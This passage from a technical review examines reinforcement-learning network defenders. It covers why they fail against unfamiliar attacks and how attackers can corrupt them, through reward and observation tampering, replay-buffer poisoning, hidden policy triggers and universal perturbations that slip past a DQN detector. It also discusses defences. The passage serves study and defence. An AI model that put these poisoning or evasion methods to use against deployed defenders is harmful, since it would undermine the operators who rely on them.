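The most common substitute is an attack that was absent from the detector's training. Alam, Monir and colleagues (2025) define zero-day detection this way in *Adaptive Defense*, for a detector based on deep reinforcement learning, and Zaro's unseen families fit the definition. *Utilising Deep Learning Techniques for Effective Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2020) quotes a different definition, traffic that matches none of the patterns in the network's existing detection tools, so the same attack can be zero-day on one network but not on another.

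Other studies use "zero-day" more loosely. Zaro cites some that use it for altered versions of known attacks, or for synthetic records generated from them. Huertas Celdrán and colleagues even used it for the malware their agent had trained on. A zero-day detection rate of 93% could therefore refer to a new attack family, a slightly altered flood attack or an attack the agent has trained on for thousands of episodes.

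Even the strictest of these tests doesn't measure novelty in the analyst's sense, because an attack on a new flaw can produce familiar traffic. A detector might have caught some of the PaperCut break-ins without recognising anything new, because the attackers used flaws from 2021 once they were inside. The same detector could miss a ten-year-old attack that was missing from its training data.

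## Why does a Q-network choose badly when the attack is unfamiliar?

The defence can fail against a new attack at several stages. The detector has to flag something unusual, and its output becomes part of the agent's observation. The Q-network converts the observation into one value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. A lower score doesn't show which stage failed, and the remedy depends on the stage.

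| Failure | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector gives no alarm | Give the trained agent perfect alerts | It defends well without retraining |
| Different attacks produce the same observation | Train a classifier to name the attack from the agent's observations | It does no better than guessing |
| The Q-values are wrong outside the training data | Compare the predicted total reward with the total that follows | The gap is much larger than on training attacks |
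| The policy relies on regularities of the training attacker | Keep the attacker's techniques but change their order or targets | The score drops, and recovers after retraining |
| No available response fits | Retrain on the new attack with perfect alerts and the same actions | The agent still fails |

One attack can cause several of these failures at once.

### The detector gives no alarm

If the detector raises no alarm during an attack, the Q-network receives the observation of a quiet network. Doing nothing is the right response to that observation, so the fault lies in the detector. Zaro's detectors missed between a quarter and three-quarters of the traffic from unseen attack families, so this failure is probably common.

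In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) gave the CAGE 2 attacker two new actions. One floods a machine's network services. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit. They used PPO to train a new attacker against each of two defenders, CardiffUni and KEEP. CardiffUni, which won CAGE 2, has separate PPO policies for the B-line and Meander attackers. KEEP represents the network as a graph so that it can defend different layouts. The table shows the percentage of steps on which the trained attacker disrupted the operational server. The B-line and Meander attackers never disrupted it.

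| Attacker's new actions | CardiffUni | KEEP | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Flooding | 61 | 43 | 0 |
| Stealthy exploit | 72 | 71 | 8 |
| Both | 67 | 63 | 0 |

For KEEP, the stealthy exploit raised disruption from 0 to 71%. The only rule change was lower detection, so missing alerts are the likely cause. CardiffUni was already losing the server on 66% of steps when monitoring caught 95% of exploits, so missing alerts were not its main problem.

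Retraining cut KEEP's figure from 71% to 8%, although monitoring still detected only one exploit in ten. An agent can therefore learn to defend against attacks it seldom detects, perhaps by placing decoys in advance. But the simulator's reward penalised compromises whether or not monitoring had detected them. A label-free reward would not have penalised most of them, so retraining might have achieved little.

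### Different attacks produce the same observation

CAGE 2 describes each machine with four bits, two for the attacker's activity and two for its level of access. If two attacks set the same bits, the agent must treat them alike, and more training on those bits won't help it distinguish them.

B-line and Meander can look the same at a single step, and according to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, no single observation is enough to tell which one is attacking. A controller that ignored the observations could do no better than guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The study's controller used the last four observations and identified the attacker correctly in every test.

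The same difficulty can arise when part of the defender's own state is hidden. In CAGE 4, where actions take several steps, the simulator discards any order to an agent that is still busy, but deducts a point if the order was a Restore. The standard observation doesn't show whether the agent is busy. KEEP and another leading defender, H-MARL Expert, use their own code to read this from the simulator. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, switched that check off without retraining. KEEP's penalty, normally about 187 points per episode, rose by 100, and H-MARL's, normally about 136, rose by 146. The actions H-MARL carried out did not change, so its entire extra loss came from Restore orders that the simulator discarded. Both defenders draw their actions at random from learned probabilities, so neither is a DQN, but a DQN without this information would face the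 same ambiguity.

### The Q-values are wrong outside the training data

A Q-network produces a value for every action whatever its input, including inputs far from anything in training. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the resulting error by starting the trained agent in a chosen state *s* and comparing its prediction with what follows:

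$$\text{VEE}(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

Here *v̂(s)* is the predicted total reward, and *v_π(s)* is the average total the agent actually earns from state *s*. A large positive result means the prediction was much too high.

One study tested a DQN on Amidar, a game in which the player scores by tracing the lines of a grid. In one example, the researchers filled in a single line before play began, and the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude even though the level was slightly closer to completion. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) likewise found that DQNs overfit to the version of an Atari game they trained on. These experiments demonstrate the failure to generalise in games, but its role in cyber-defence agents is still mostly an inference.

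Q-learning can have this problem even without a neural network. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates it with tabular Q-learning on a grid of 25 cells. During training, the agent always started in one corner and quickly learned the best route to the goal. If it had explored in the usual way, by occasionally acting at random, it often took a poor route when started in a different corner, because it had seldom visited that part of the grid. An agent that favoured rarely tried actions reliably found the best route from both corners. Similarly, a defender that learns one efficient response to an intrusion may learn little about what to do when that response fails.

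Errors also spread through the Bellman update, because each target uses the highest estimated value at the next step. If that estimate is for an action missing from the data, it is a guess. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting inaccuracy extrapolation error. It adds to the overestimation that taking a maximum already causes during training. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains that an agent that keeps learning can correct an overestimate by trying the action and seeing the result, but one that learns only from fixed data can't. A deployed defender with frozen weights therefore repeats its mistake, while one that keeps learning has to make the mistake on a live network before it can correct it.

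### Why the highest Q-value carries no doubt

The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it always picks something, even when the attack is unfamiliar. It makes the same choice whether the top two values are −5 and −5.1 or −5 and −50. Even a wide gap doesn't show that the choice is sound, since both values may be guesses that training never corrected.

A Q-value is an average, so a value of −5 could mean a certain loss of 5 or a 10% chance of losing 50. Jiang and colleagues separate this uncertainty, which comes from chance, from uncertainty caused by too little data. They estimate the second kind by training several copies of the network's final layers and measuring how much their outputs differ. An ordinary DQN estimates neither kind. PPO's action probabilities don't solve the problem, because they also come from a network that may never have trained on anything like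 the current attack.

A separate monitor can detect some unfamiliar situations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) recorded which observation followed each combination of observation and action over 10,000 CAGE 2 episodes per attacker. Their monitor flags any transition missing from that record, whichever algorithm trained the agent. It flagged only 15 of 1,000 new episodes against Meander and one of 1,000 against B-line. When Meander switched to B-line's strategy partway through an episode, the monitor flagged the change at the next step. The agent may still respond correctly to a transition that the monitor flags. The monitor would also miss an attack that triggers no alarm, because the observations would look like those of a quiet network.

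### Habits learned from one attacker

Some failures occur even when every technique is familiar. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* tested three PPO defenders against both CAGE 2 attackers over 100 steps.

| Trained against | Observation | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 53 bits | −14.43 | −145.26 |
| B-line | 27 numbers | −12.95 | −269.64 |
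| Meander | 52 bits | −24.91 | −17.71 |

The defender that scored best against B-line scored worst against Meander, where it fell below the simple rule of always using Restore. B-line follows a fixed route, which probably explains why defenders trained against it were so narrow. Meander explores more of the network, so its opponent has to learn to protect more of it.

CardiffUni's result in the first row of the disruption table is also strong evidence of this failure. The trained attacker disrupted the server on 66% of steps even though it used only the original actions.

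A drop in score alone doesn't show that unfamiliarity is the cause, because the new attacker may simply be more dangerous. KEEP scored about −15 against B-line and −42 against the trained attacker that used the original actions. Retraining improved the −42 only to −36, so most of the loss was probably due to a stronger opponent. Against stealthy exploits, retraining improved the score from −758 to −55, so most of that loss was avoidable.

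Rice and colleagues also changed an attacker's behaviour without adding techniques. The modified attacker exploits machines faster, returns more often to machines it already controls and spends more of its time doing damage. KEEP's penalty rose about sixfold to 1,116 points, and H-MARL's rose by a similar factor to 843. Any defender would probably lose more to such an attacker. Rice and colleagues did not retrain either defender against it, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from poor generalisation.

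### What defenders rely on

Researchers can test what a policy relies on by withholding one kind of input, a method called feature ablation. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, the PPO defender trained against Meander scored about −18 with all its inputs. It scored −45 without information about which machines had been scanned, and −781 without information about the attacker's access. The latter is worse than the −566 that the competition's organisers recorded for random actions.

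This shows that the policy depends on the access information, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret because removing an input also creates observations that never occurred in training. The drop therefore reflects both the missing information and poor choices in unfamiliar situations. A second method, SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to each output, also ranked access first and scans second. All this evidence comes from PPO defenders.

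In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) analysed the actions of two PPO-based defenders from CAGE 2, CardiffUni and third-placed Mindrake. About 56% of CardiffUni's actions were Remove, but only about one Remove in 200 targeted a machine where the attacker had the limited access that Remove can clear. When the two defenders used Restore, 65–70% of the machines had only that limited access, so Remove would have worked without a penalty. These habits were good enough to win the competition, but they don't suggest that the policy had learned a general rule for matching the response to the intrusion.

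Mindrake relied more on decoys. Every exploit attempt in the enterprise subnet encountered at least one decoy, while most attempts in the user subnet encountered none. This placement suits a defence against attackers whose main target lies beyond the enterprise subnet. Kiely and colleagues also found that defenders' strategies fitted the scripted attackers, with more varied responses to Meander than to B-line. Mindrake's decoys would probably do little to stop an intruder who wanted data from the user machines, though neither study tested this.

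### A decoy on the wrong server

Suppose an alert appears on a user machine, and in training the attacker always moves from there to server A. The defender can place a decoy on server A or server B without penalty, or restore the user machine for a penalty of 1. A decoy on the server the attacker moves to delays the attacker long enough for the defender to evict it, so the next-step value is −1. If the attacker reaches an unprotected server, the next-step value is −10. If the defender restores the machine immediately, the next-step value is also −1, because the attacker may return. The discount factor is 0.9.

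A decoy on server A is therefore worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and a decoy on server B is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Restoring is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. Now a network change opens a route to server B, and the attacker always takes it.

| Response | True value, old path | True value, new path | Agent's estimate when the path changes | Estimate after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy on server A | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.9 | −2.44 |
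| Decoy on server B | −9.0 | −0.9 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Restore user machine | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 |

The alert on the user machine looks the same as before, so the Q-values don't change and the agent protects server A. The estimated value of this action is −0.9, but its actual value is now −9, so the estimate is 8.1 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first failure lowers the estimate to −1.71, which is still the highest of the three actions. The second failure lowers it to −2.44, and the agent switches to restoring.

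The agent has now stopped losing servers, but it still hasn't found the best response. Its estimate for placing a decoy on server B remains −9, and without random exploration it will never try that action. It would need to place the decoy 20 times before the estimate rose above −1.9.

If the attacker chose between the routes unpredictably, restoring would be the best response whenever the attacker took the new route between about 12% and 88% of the time. The agent could do better if a designer added an input that distinguishes the routes, such as whether the attacker has scanned server B. If the observation already contained that input but it never mattered in training, the agent would need training on both routes to learn to use it.

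Wolk and colleagues found a similar pattern in their test with extra routes to the enterprise servers. In 100-step games, their multi-ensemble's penalty against B-line rose from 11.5 to 19.4, while the penalty against Meander stayed at about 19. They think the PPO defenders had learned optimisations specific to B-line's old route. The scores support this, but they don't show that misplaced decoys caused the loss.

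### No available response fits

CAGE 2's defender can't cancel a stolen password, so on a real network an intruder might log in again after each Restore. Even if the Q-network ranked every response correctly, the best one would still fail. Very low values for all actions could be a sign of this, but only if the estimates were accurate.

In Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues' defenders could not prevent the next compromise when they moved first and had no decoys. In CAGE 2, by contrast, KEEP recovered after retraining, which shows that the existing responses were enough against flooding and stealthy exploits.

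Hicks and colleagues warn that a narrow or abstract set of actions can prevent an agent from learning a defence that would work in deployment. They also argue that how designers formulate the task limits progress in this field more than the choice of algorithm, such as PPO or DQN. The evidence on missing alerts and hidden conditions supports this argument, since neither problem comes from the learning algorithm.

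### A wrong reward or poor generalisation?

A Q-network can respond badly to an attack because the reward function rewarded the wrong behaviour in training, or because the reward function was sound but the policy generalised badly. Designers can distinguish the two by calculating the reward that the function would give the failed response. A high reward means the function is wrong, while a low one means the policy generalised badly.

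For the Beurk rootkit on the Raspberry Pi, the reward was wrong, since incorrect responses usually earned +1. More training with that reward would have reinforced the mistake, whereas perfect rewards corrected much of it. But in Wolk and colleagues' swapped-server test, the reward did register the damage, so the remedy is more varied training or a better description of the network.

A policy can also competently pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues distinguish this failure from exploiting a flawed reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes it to features that predict reward in training but not afterwards. In the decoy example, protecting server A and protecting the network had the same effect until the path changed. Training on both paths would separate the two goals, but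 making the agent better at placing decoys on server A would not. This fits the warning in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that methods which usually improve generalisation may be useless or harmful in such cases. Researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in other deep-learning systems, but that it also occurs in network defenders is an inference.

### Why further training may be slow

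The agent in the decoy example changed its choice after two failures because each one immediately updated the estimate. A DQN instead stores each failure in its replay buffer and trains on random samples. Suppose the buffer holds 200,000 steps, 100 of them from a new attack, and each training batch contains 32. With the uniform sampling that *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes, the average number of new steps per batch is

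$$32 \times \frac{100}{200{,}000} = 0.016$$

At that rate, a new step appears about once every 62 batches. If the agent trains on one batch every four steps, as Haider and colleagues' DQN did, it uses the new data about once every 250 steps. At the Raspberry Pi's interval of two minutes a step, 250 steps take more than eight hours.

The old data also pulls the estimate back. Suppose the buffer contains 1,000 records in which a decoy on server A worked and 100 in which it failed. The average value is then

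$$\frac{1{,}000 \times (-0.9) + 100 \times (-9)}{1{,}100} \approx -1.64$$

This is still better than the −1.9 for restoring, so the agent would keep choosing the decoy however long it trained on that buffer. It would need about 141 failures to switch to restoring, or fewer if new records had overwritten some of the old successes.

Prioritised replay, which favours steps with large prediction errors, speeds this up. If the new steps had errors 20 times as large as the rest and sampling were proportional to error, a new step would appear about once every three batches. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) also gives each new step the highest priority so that the agent trains on it at least once.

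Priorities become outdated because the agent updates a step's priority only when it samples that step, and noisy Q-values make prioritised training less stable, as *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) explains. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) adds that uneven sampling biases the value estimates. In the decoy example, oversampling the failures would make the new path seem more common than it is. Prioritising can't help with an attack that the reward doesn't register, because a wrong response then produces no surprise.

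A smaller buffer would give new attacks more weight, but the agent might forget old ones. If the buffer held only 2,000 steps, each batch would contain an average of 1.6 of the 100 new steps. But at two minutes a step, the buffer would cover less than three days and would usually miss an attack that occurs once a month. Osei's DQN robot similarly slipped back towards its old behaviour when new experience overwrote its demonstrations.

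PPO discards old data after a few passes, so the designer has to keep supplying familiar attacks. Potteiger and colleagues did this by mixing B-line and Meander into KEEP's retraining. After KEEP had adapted to flooding and stealthy exploits together, its score still fell from −14.9 to −21.2 against B-line and from −16.8 to −18.8 against Meander. With their listed settings, a training run takes 1.25 million steps, or nearly five years at two minutes a step. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) therefore describes training such agents from scratch on operational networks as infeasible.

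## Can an attacker exploit the way the agent learns?

Most of the new attacks described so far, including RandomMeander, were unfamiliar to the agent by chance and were not designed to exploit a particular defender. But an intruder who suspects that a learning agent guards a network can look for the errors that would most weaken its defence.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) show that the harm from detection errors depends heavily on which errors occur. They trained defenders on an emulated network of 100 virtual machines, managed by real network-control software. The results hardly changed as long as the detector found at least 75% of compromised machines. But when an attacker falsified the status of up to four carefully chosen machines at each training step, the defenders lost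 the network's critical server in almost every run.

### What the attacker needs

An attacker can interfere with the agent's training or mislead the trained agent. To interfere with training, the attacker must be able to change the data the agent learns from, for example by controlling the machines that report to it. To mislead the trained agent, the attacker may only need to change its own traffic or tactics.

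The method of attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate which changes do the most damage. In a black-box attack, it has no such access, so it trains a stand-in model and relies on the target making the same mistakes.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a study of controllers for mobile networks, divides interference into two kinds. The attacker can alter observations and rewards as the agent collects them, or alter the stored records that the agent trains on later. The second kind is a particular concern for a DQN, which may train on each record in its replay buffer dozens of times. Altered data can also plant a hidden trigger in the policy, which then behaves normally until the attacker sends the trigger. Ordinary tests would therefore probably not reveal the problem.

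### An attacker trained against the defender

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, built an attacker from language models, one of which plans a strategy from a summary of earlier attacks. They trained this planner separately against each of five PPO defenders, whose weights stayed frozen. They did not tamper with the defenders' training or inputs. Four of the defenders came from CAGE 4, and the CAGE 4 scores below are averages over 500-step episodes.

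| PPO defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, first version | −133 | −850 |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −2,242 |
| Independent agents | −171 | −1,717 |

The penalty rose by 628% on average, to about seven times its original size. In another simulator, CyberWheel, the fifth defender's reward fell from 4,575 to 36.

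Some of this damage came from facing a more capable attacker, since the same planner raised the CAGE 4 penalties by an average of 183% even without training. The rest could come from weaknesses in each defender, or from the planner getting better at the simulator in general. Testing each trained planner against the other defenders would help separate these two causes.

None of these defenders was a DQN. With random exploration switched off, a DQN always takes the same action for the same observation, which might make it easier to exploit than a PPO defender that samples its actions.

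Few researchers run such tests. McFadden and colleagues found that 23 of the 66 papers they reviewed did not account for conditions that change over time. The most common omission was the changing behaviour of other actors, for example, when a study of network defence assumes a fixed attacker.

### Corrupting the training data

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of interference with training in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*. In software-defined networking, a central program controls how traffic moves, and an agent can use that program to isolate or reconnect machines. They tested two defenders, a Double DQN with prioritised replay and an A3C agent, on an emulated network of 32 machines. Without interference, the Double DQN kept 21 machines safe and connected to the critical server, and A3C kept 20.

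In one experiment, the attacker reversed the sign of 5% of the Double DQN's rewards. This delayed learning, sometimes considerably, but the agent still found the best actions. One likely reason is that a Q-value is an average. If the reversals were spread evenly, the average reward for every action would shrink to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 of its true value, so their ranking would stay the same.

False observations did much more harm. At each step, the attacker made one clean machine look compromised and one compromised machine look clean. An attacker with full access to the model and a free choice of machines cut the number saved from 21 to 3.3 for the Double DQN, and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. When the attacker could falsify only a few fixed machines, the defenders still saved less than half as many as without interference. Attacks planned on a stand-in model were only slightly less effective, even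 when the stand-in used the other algorithm.

The attacker altered only 5% of the rewards but could falsify every observation, so the study does not show that rewards are safer from tampering than observations. The attack on observations was weaker but still worked when the attacker falsified them only in the first three steps of each episode.

Han and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training, which prepares a model to withstand tampering by adjusting its training data. Whenever the Double DQN deliberately chose an action and earned a positive reward, they raised that reward by 5% to offset the attacker's efforts to steer it away from good actions. They report that this made training "much less vulnerable" to the restricted attack, but they give the results only as a chart and call them preliminary. Without an attack, the adjustment could delay learning, but the agent still found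 the best actions.

When the group moved to the 100-machine network in 2019, they found that the method no longer worked well, even though the attacker now saw only a third or half of the network.

### A stronger defence and its cost

The 2019 study replaced that method with an "inversion" defence. For each training record, the defender assumes that a few machines' reported statuses are false. It then reverses the statuses whose reversal most reduces the estimated value, or the probability, of the action it currently favours.

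In the tests of the strongest attack, the critical server was compromised in almost 100% of runs without this defence and in less than 30% on average with it. The defence helped both the Double DQN and A3C agents, even when the defender guessed the wrong number of false reports. When there was no attack, agents using the defence usually still learned the best response, and the Double DQN agents that didn't saved only one machine fewer.

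The defence's main drawback is that it slows training. Han and colleagues call the slowdown significant but don't give a figure. The defender must check all 100 machines for every record, so a network of 1,000 would need ten times as many checks. The method also relies on the agent's own estimates to decide which reports are false, and those estimates are poor early in training.

Neither study reports a test against an attacker that knows about the defence and adapts to it, which is a serious gap. In their 2018 review of earlier work, mostly on image classifiers, Han and colleagues note that several published defences failed once attackers took them into account.

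### Does secrecy help?

Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is not an effective defence, because attacks planned on a stand-in model also worked on the real agent. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) had already found a similar effect in a game, where observations altered to mislead one DQN also misled a second DQN with a similar design, trained on the same stored experience.

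However, *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (2021) found that inputs designed to fool one model of network data often failed to fool another. In one set of tests, inputs that fooled one model at least 98% of the time fooled a model trained on a different dataset at most 11% of the time.

The training data probably explains the difference. Han and colleagues' stand-in models learned on all or part of the target's own network, while the models in the 2021 tests had learned from unrelated data. If this explanation is right, hiding the network's layout and the training data may help more than hiding the algorithm. The 2019 results also suggest this, since attacks were generally more effective when the attacker could see half of the network instead of a third.

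### The 2023 follow-up

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023) adapted the 2018 attack on observations for games in which both sides learn. They compared Double DQN with NEC2DQN, the DQN from their earlier study that has an added fast-learning memory. The attacker had full access to the defender's model. Each figure is the number of games the defender won out of ten.

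| Defender | Turn limit | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 50,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Double DQN | 500,000 | 5 | 1 |
| NEC2DQN | 50,000 | 6 | 6 |
| NEC2DQN | 500,000 | 3 | 3 |

They conclude that Double DQN is the more vulnerable of the two, but the evidence is weak. Its wins in these longer games fell from 8 of 20 to 2 of 20. If interference had no effect, a difference that large would still arise about 6% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Each defender also faced an attacker that used the other algorithm, so Double DQN may have lost more because its opponent gained more from the interference.

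The study also included games of up to 5,000 turns. The Double DQN won seven out of ten of these both with and without interference. But those results are unreliable. The published lengths of the ten short games with interference are identical for the two defenders, which suggests a copying error.

### Misleading a trained detector

Interfering with training usually takes privileged access, but any intruder can change its own traffic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well small changes could hide attacks from a DQN detector. The detector used 76 measurements to label records from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as normal or malicious. It labelled 99.78% of unaltered test records correctly.

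The researchers assumed that the attacker had full access to the trained model. They looked for a *universal perturbation*, a single set of small changes that the attacker can prepare in advance and apply to every malicious record. This is more practical than calculating new changes for each connection.

Traffic measurements depend on one another, so arbitrary changes could describe traffic that can't exist. For example, a connection can't send more packets in the same time without a higher packet rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed only five measurements directly: the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and the duration. They recalculated eight others from those five and left the remaining 63 alone. They limited the perturbation to 4% of a measurement's normalised range.

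When changes were limited to 1%, the detector missed about 20% of attacks and its accuracy was 93%. With a 3% limit, the strongest method made it miss about 90%, and accuracy fell to about 65%. Two standard methods that calculate a separate change for each record made it miss only about 40%, even at the largest change size. Those two methods were much more effective without the realism rules, so studies that lack such rules probably overstate the danger.

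Attacks made up 38% of the test records. If attacks were only one record in 1,000, the same failure would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice it.

The researchers altered recorded measurements instead of sending altered traffic through a network. In real traffic, some of the 63 measurements they kept fixed, such as the variation in packet size, would probably change too, which might reveal the attack. Zaro's neural networks still caught 91–95% of altered attacks, so the loss also depends heavily on the detector and on how the attacker chooses the changes.

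Zhang and colleagues didn't test a defence. The usual one is to add correctly labelled altered attacks to the training data. This should be straightforward for a detector like theirs, which receives a reward for each correct label, but a label-free system doesn't have the labels this requires.

### When the attacker's traffic sets the reward

A defender trained in a simulator and then frozen can't learn anything false from an attacker after deployment, though misleading inputs may still cause it to make mistakes. A label-free agent that keeps learning is more exposed, because an attacker can add to its training data by sending traffic, without having to break in.

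DeepEdgeIDS illustrates the risk. Jamshidi and colleagues include the anomaly score and packet rate in its reward, and a flooding attacker can influence both. If the attacker reduces the flood for reasons unrelated to the agent's latest response, the agent is still rewarded for that response. Enough misleading rewards could teach it to prefer a weak response.

The attacker also has a disproportionate influence on the replay buffer, because the buffer stores only steps taken during alarms. Suppose the system runs for a million steps, and alarms on 50,000 of them fill the buffer. An attacker that caused 5,000 of those alarms was active for only 0.5% of the time but supplied 10% of the training records, or about six in each batch of 64. Storing quiet steps too would make the attacker's share much smaller, but it would also make genuine attacks rarer in training.

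An attacker may even influence what counts as normal. The published procedure for DeepEdgeIDS updates only the DQN during operation, but operators would eventually have to retrain the autoencoder on recent traffic as the network changed, and that traffic might include the attacker's. Han and colleagues cite research from 2009 on "boiling frog" attacks, which gradually corrupt the data an anomaly detector learns from. If each retraining can raise the alarm threshold by 5%, 15 retrainings can double it.

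The 2009 researchers proposed a detector based on robust statistics, which give extreme records less influence over the definition of normal. Designers could also compare each retrained detector with a fixed one trained on data from a period they believe was free of attacks. This would reveal slow drift but also raise false alarms whenever legitimate traffic grew.

These risks to label-free agents follow from the design, but no one seems to have published a demonstration of them against a DQN defender, even in a simulator. Jamshidi and colleagues tested DeepEdgeIDS on physical gateways, but with floods meant to overwhelm the gateway, not to mislead the agent. The evidence for the other threats comes from simulators (Masukawa and colleagues), emulated networks (Han and colleagues; Borchjes and colleagues) and recorded traffic (Zhang and colleagues). None of these groups attacked a learning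 defender on a live network, where the attacker would have to find out what the agent was doing without alerting the people who run it.

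## Which training methods help against attacks not seen before?

KEEP, the graph-based CAGE 2 defender, learned to withstand stealthy exploits only by training against them in a simulator. On a live network, a defender must provide some protection the first time an attack appears. Researchers have tried to achieve this by varying the attackers in training, combining specialist policies, changing how the policy processes network data, and training an attacker alongside the defender.

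These methods are easy to overrate because an agent that copes with a new network may still fail against a new attack. Familiar attacks on a new network set off familiar alerts in new places, whereas a new attack may set off unfamiliar alerts or none. Most studies of policy design have tested new networks, and most tests of new attackers change the order or timing of familiar actions without adding a new technique.

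### Varying the attackers

The simplest method is to pick an attacker at random for each training episode, so that the policy can't rely on one attacker's behaviour. Training against several attackers need not weaken the defence against any one of them. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained separate PPO defenders for CAGE 2 against B-line, Meander or both. The defender trained against both scored slightly better against Meander than the one trained only against Meander.

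Training on a series of attackers seems to help modestly against unfamiliar ones. In Wolk and colleagues' tests against RandomMeander, the two PPO defenders trained this way lost less than the tuned single model, though ensembles of several models did about as well as one of those two defenders.

*The MAL Simulator* varies the network too. Each training episode uses one of 30 versions of a network, one of three attacker strategies (random, breadth-first or depth-first) and a random entry point. Two million steps of training took about two hours. With this much variety, the defender trains less on each situation. An episode lasts at least 120 steps, so two million steps allow at most about 16,700 episodes, or about 185 for each pairing of network and attacker.

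Averaging over attackers can also hide a weakness. Suppose 95% of training episodes use a common attacker and 5% a rare one. A policy that loses 10 points to the common attacker and 100 to the rare one loses 14.5 points on average, so training favours it over a policy that loses 15 points to each. A designer can avoid this by including the rare attacker in training more often than it occurs in reality.

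The method does not depend on the learning algorithm. A DQN's replay buffer might help, because each training batch would mix records from several attackers, but all the comparisons above used PPO.

### Specialists under a controller

A designer can instead train one policy for each attacker and add a controller that chooses between them. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) describes a defender of this kind that won the first CAGE challenge. It has two PPO specialists, one trained against B-line and one against Meander, and a learned controller that picks one of them at every step.

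| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist alone | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Meander specialist alone | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Learned controller | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Always the right specialist | −10.70 | −6.12 |
| A random specialist at each step | −41.68 | −33.52 |

The controller did about as well as a perfect choice would have. Kiely and colleagues likewise judged hierarchical agents the most capable class in CAGE 2. But the controller had trained against both active attackers, so the table shows that it can recognise a familiar opponent but does not test it against a new one.

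King and colleagues tested that harder case on CardiffUni, the CAGE 2 winner, which uses a handwritten rule to choose between its PPO specialists. They slowed both attackers by giving them a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn, as a human intruder might. This made the attackers weaker and gave them no new actions. CardiffUni's score still fell by as much as 1,982%, a penalty about 21 times as large, because its rule misclassified the slowed Meander as B-line and chose the wrong specialist.

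A controller with only two options must treat every attacker as one of two known types. A third option, a general policy for attackers that fit neither type, might limit the damage, but the controller would still need to detect when to use it.

The controller has so few options that a DQN should suit it. For the specialists, Foley and colleagues considered Ape-X DQN, a version that collects experience from many simulators at once, but found that PPO learned better when they added a curiosity bonus. This bonus, which rewards the agent for actions whose results it can't yet predict, improved the B-line specialist's score by nearly a factor of two.

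### Reading the network as a graph

An ordinary policy receives a list in which each position always describes the same machine. A graph policy receives the machines and the connections between them. In each layer of its network, the program averages every machine's description with those of its neighbours, then applies the same small set of weights to each result:

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W)$$

Each row of *H* describes one machine, *Â* records the connections, *W* holds the weights, and σ is a simple function applied to each number separately. Now renumber the machines with a matrix *P* that only changes their order. The descriptions become *PH* and the connections *PÂPᵀ*. Because *PᵀP* is the identity matrix,

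$$\sigma(P\hat{A}P^T P H W) = \sigma(P\hat{A} H W) = P\,\sigma(\hat{A} H W)$$

Reordering the machines reorders the output in the same way but doesn't otherwise change it. If the policy also uses shared weights to score each machine's possible actions, each machine keeps its scores when the order changes. The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of machines, so the policy can run on a larger network without retraining.

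King and colleagues trained several graph policies in Yawning Titan, each on one random network, and tested them on 50 others of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a machine.

| Graph policy | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, machines in fixed positions | 0.425 | −0.133 | −0.097 |
| PPO, each machine scored separately | 0.268 | 0.544 | 0.931 |
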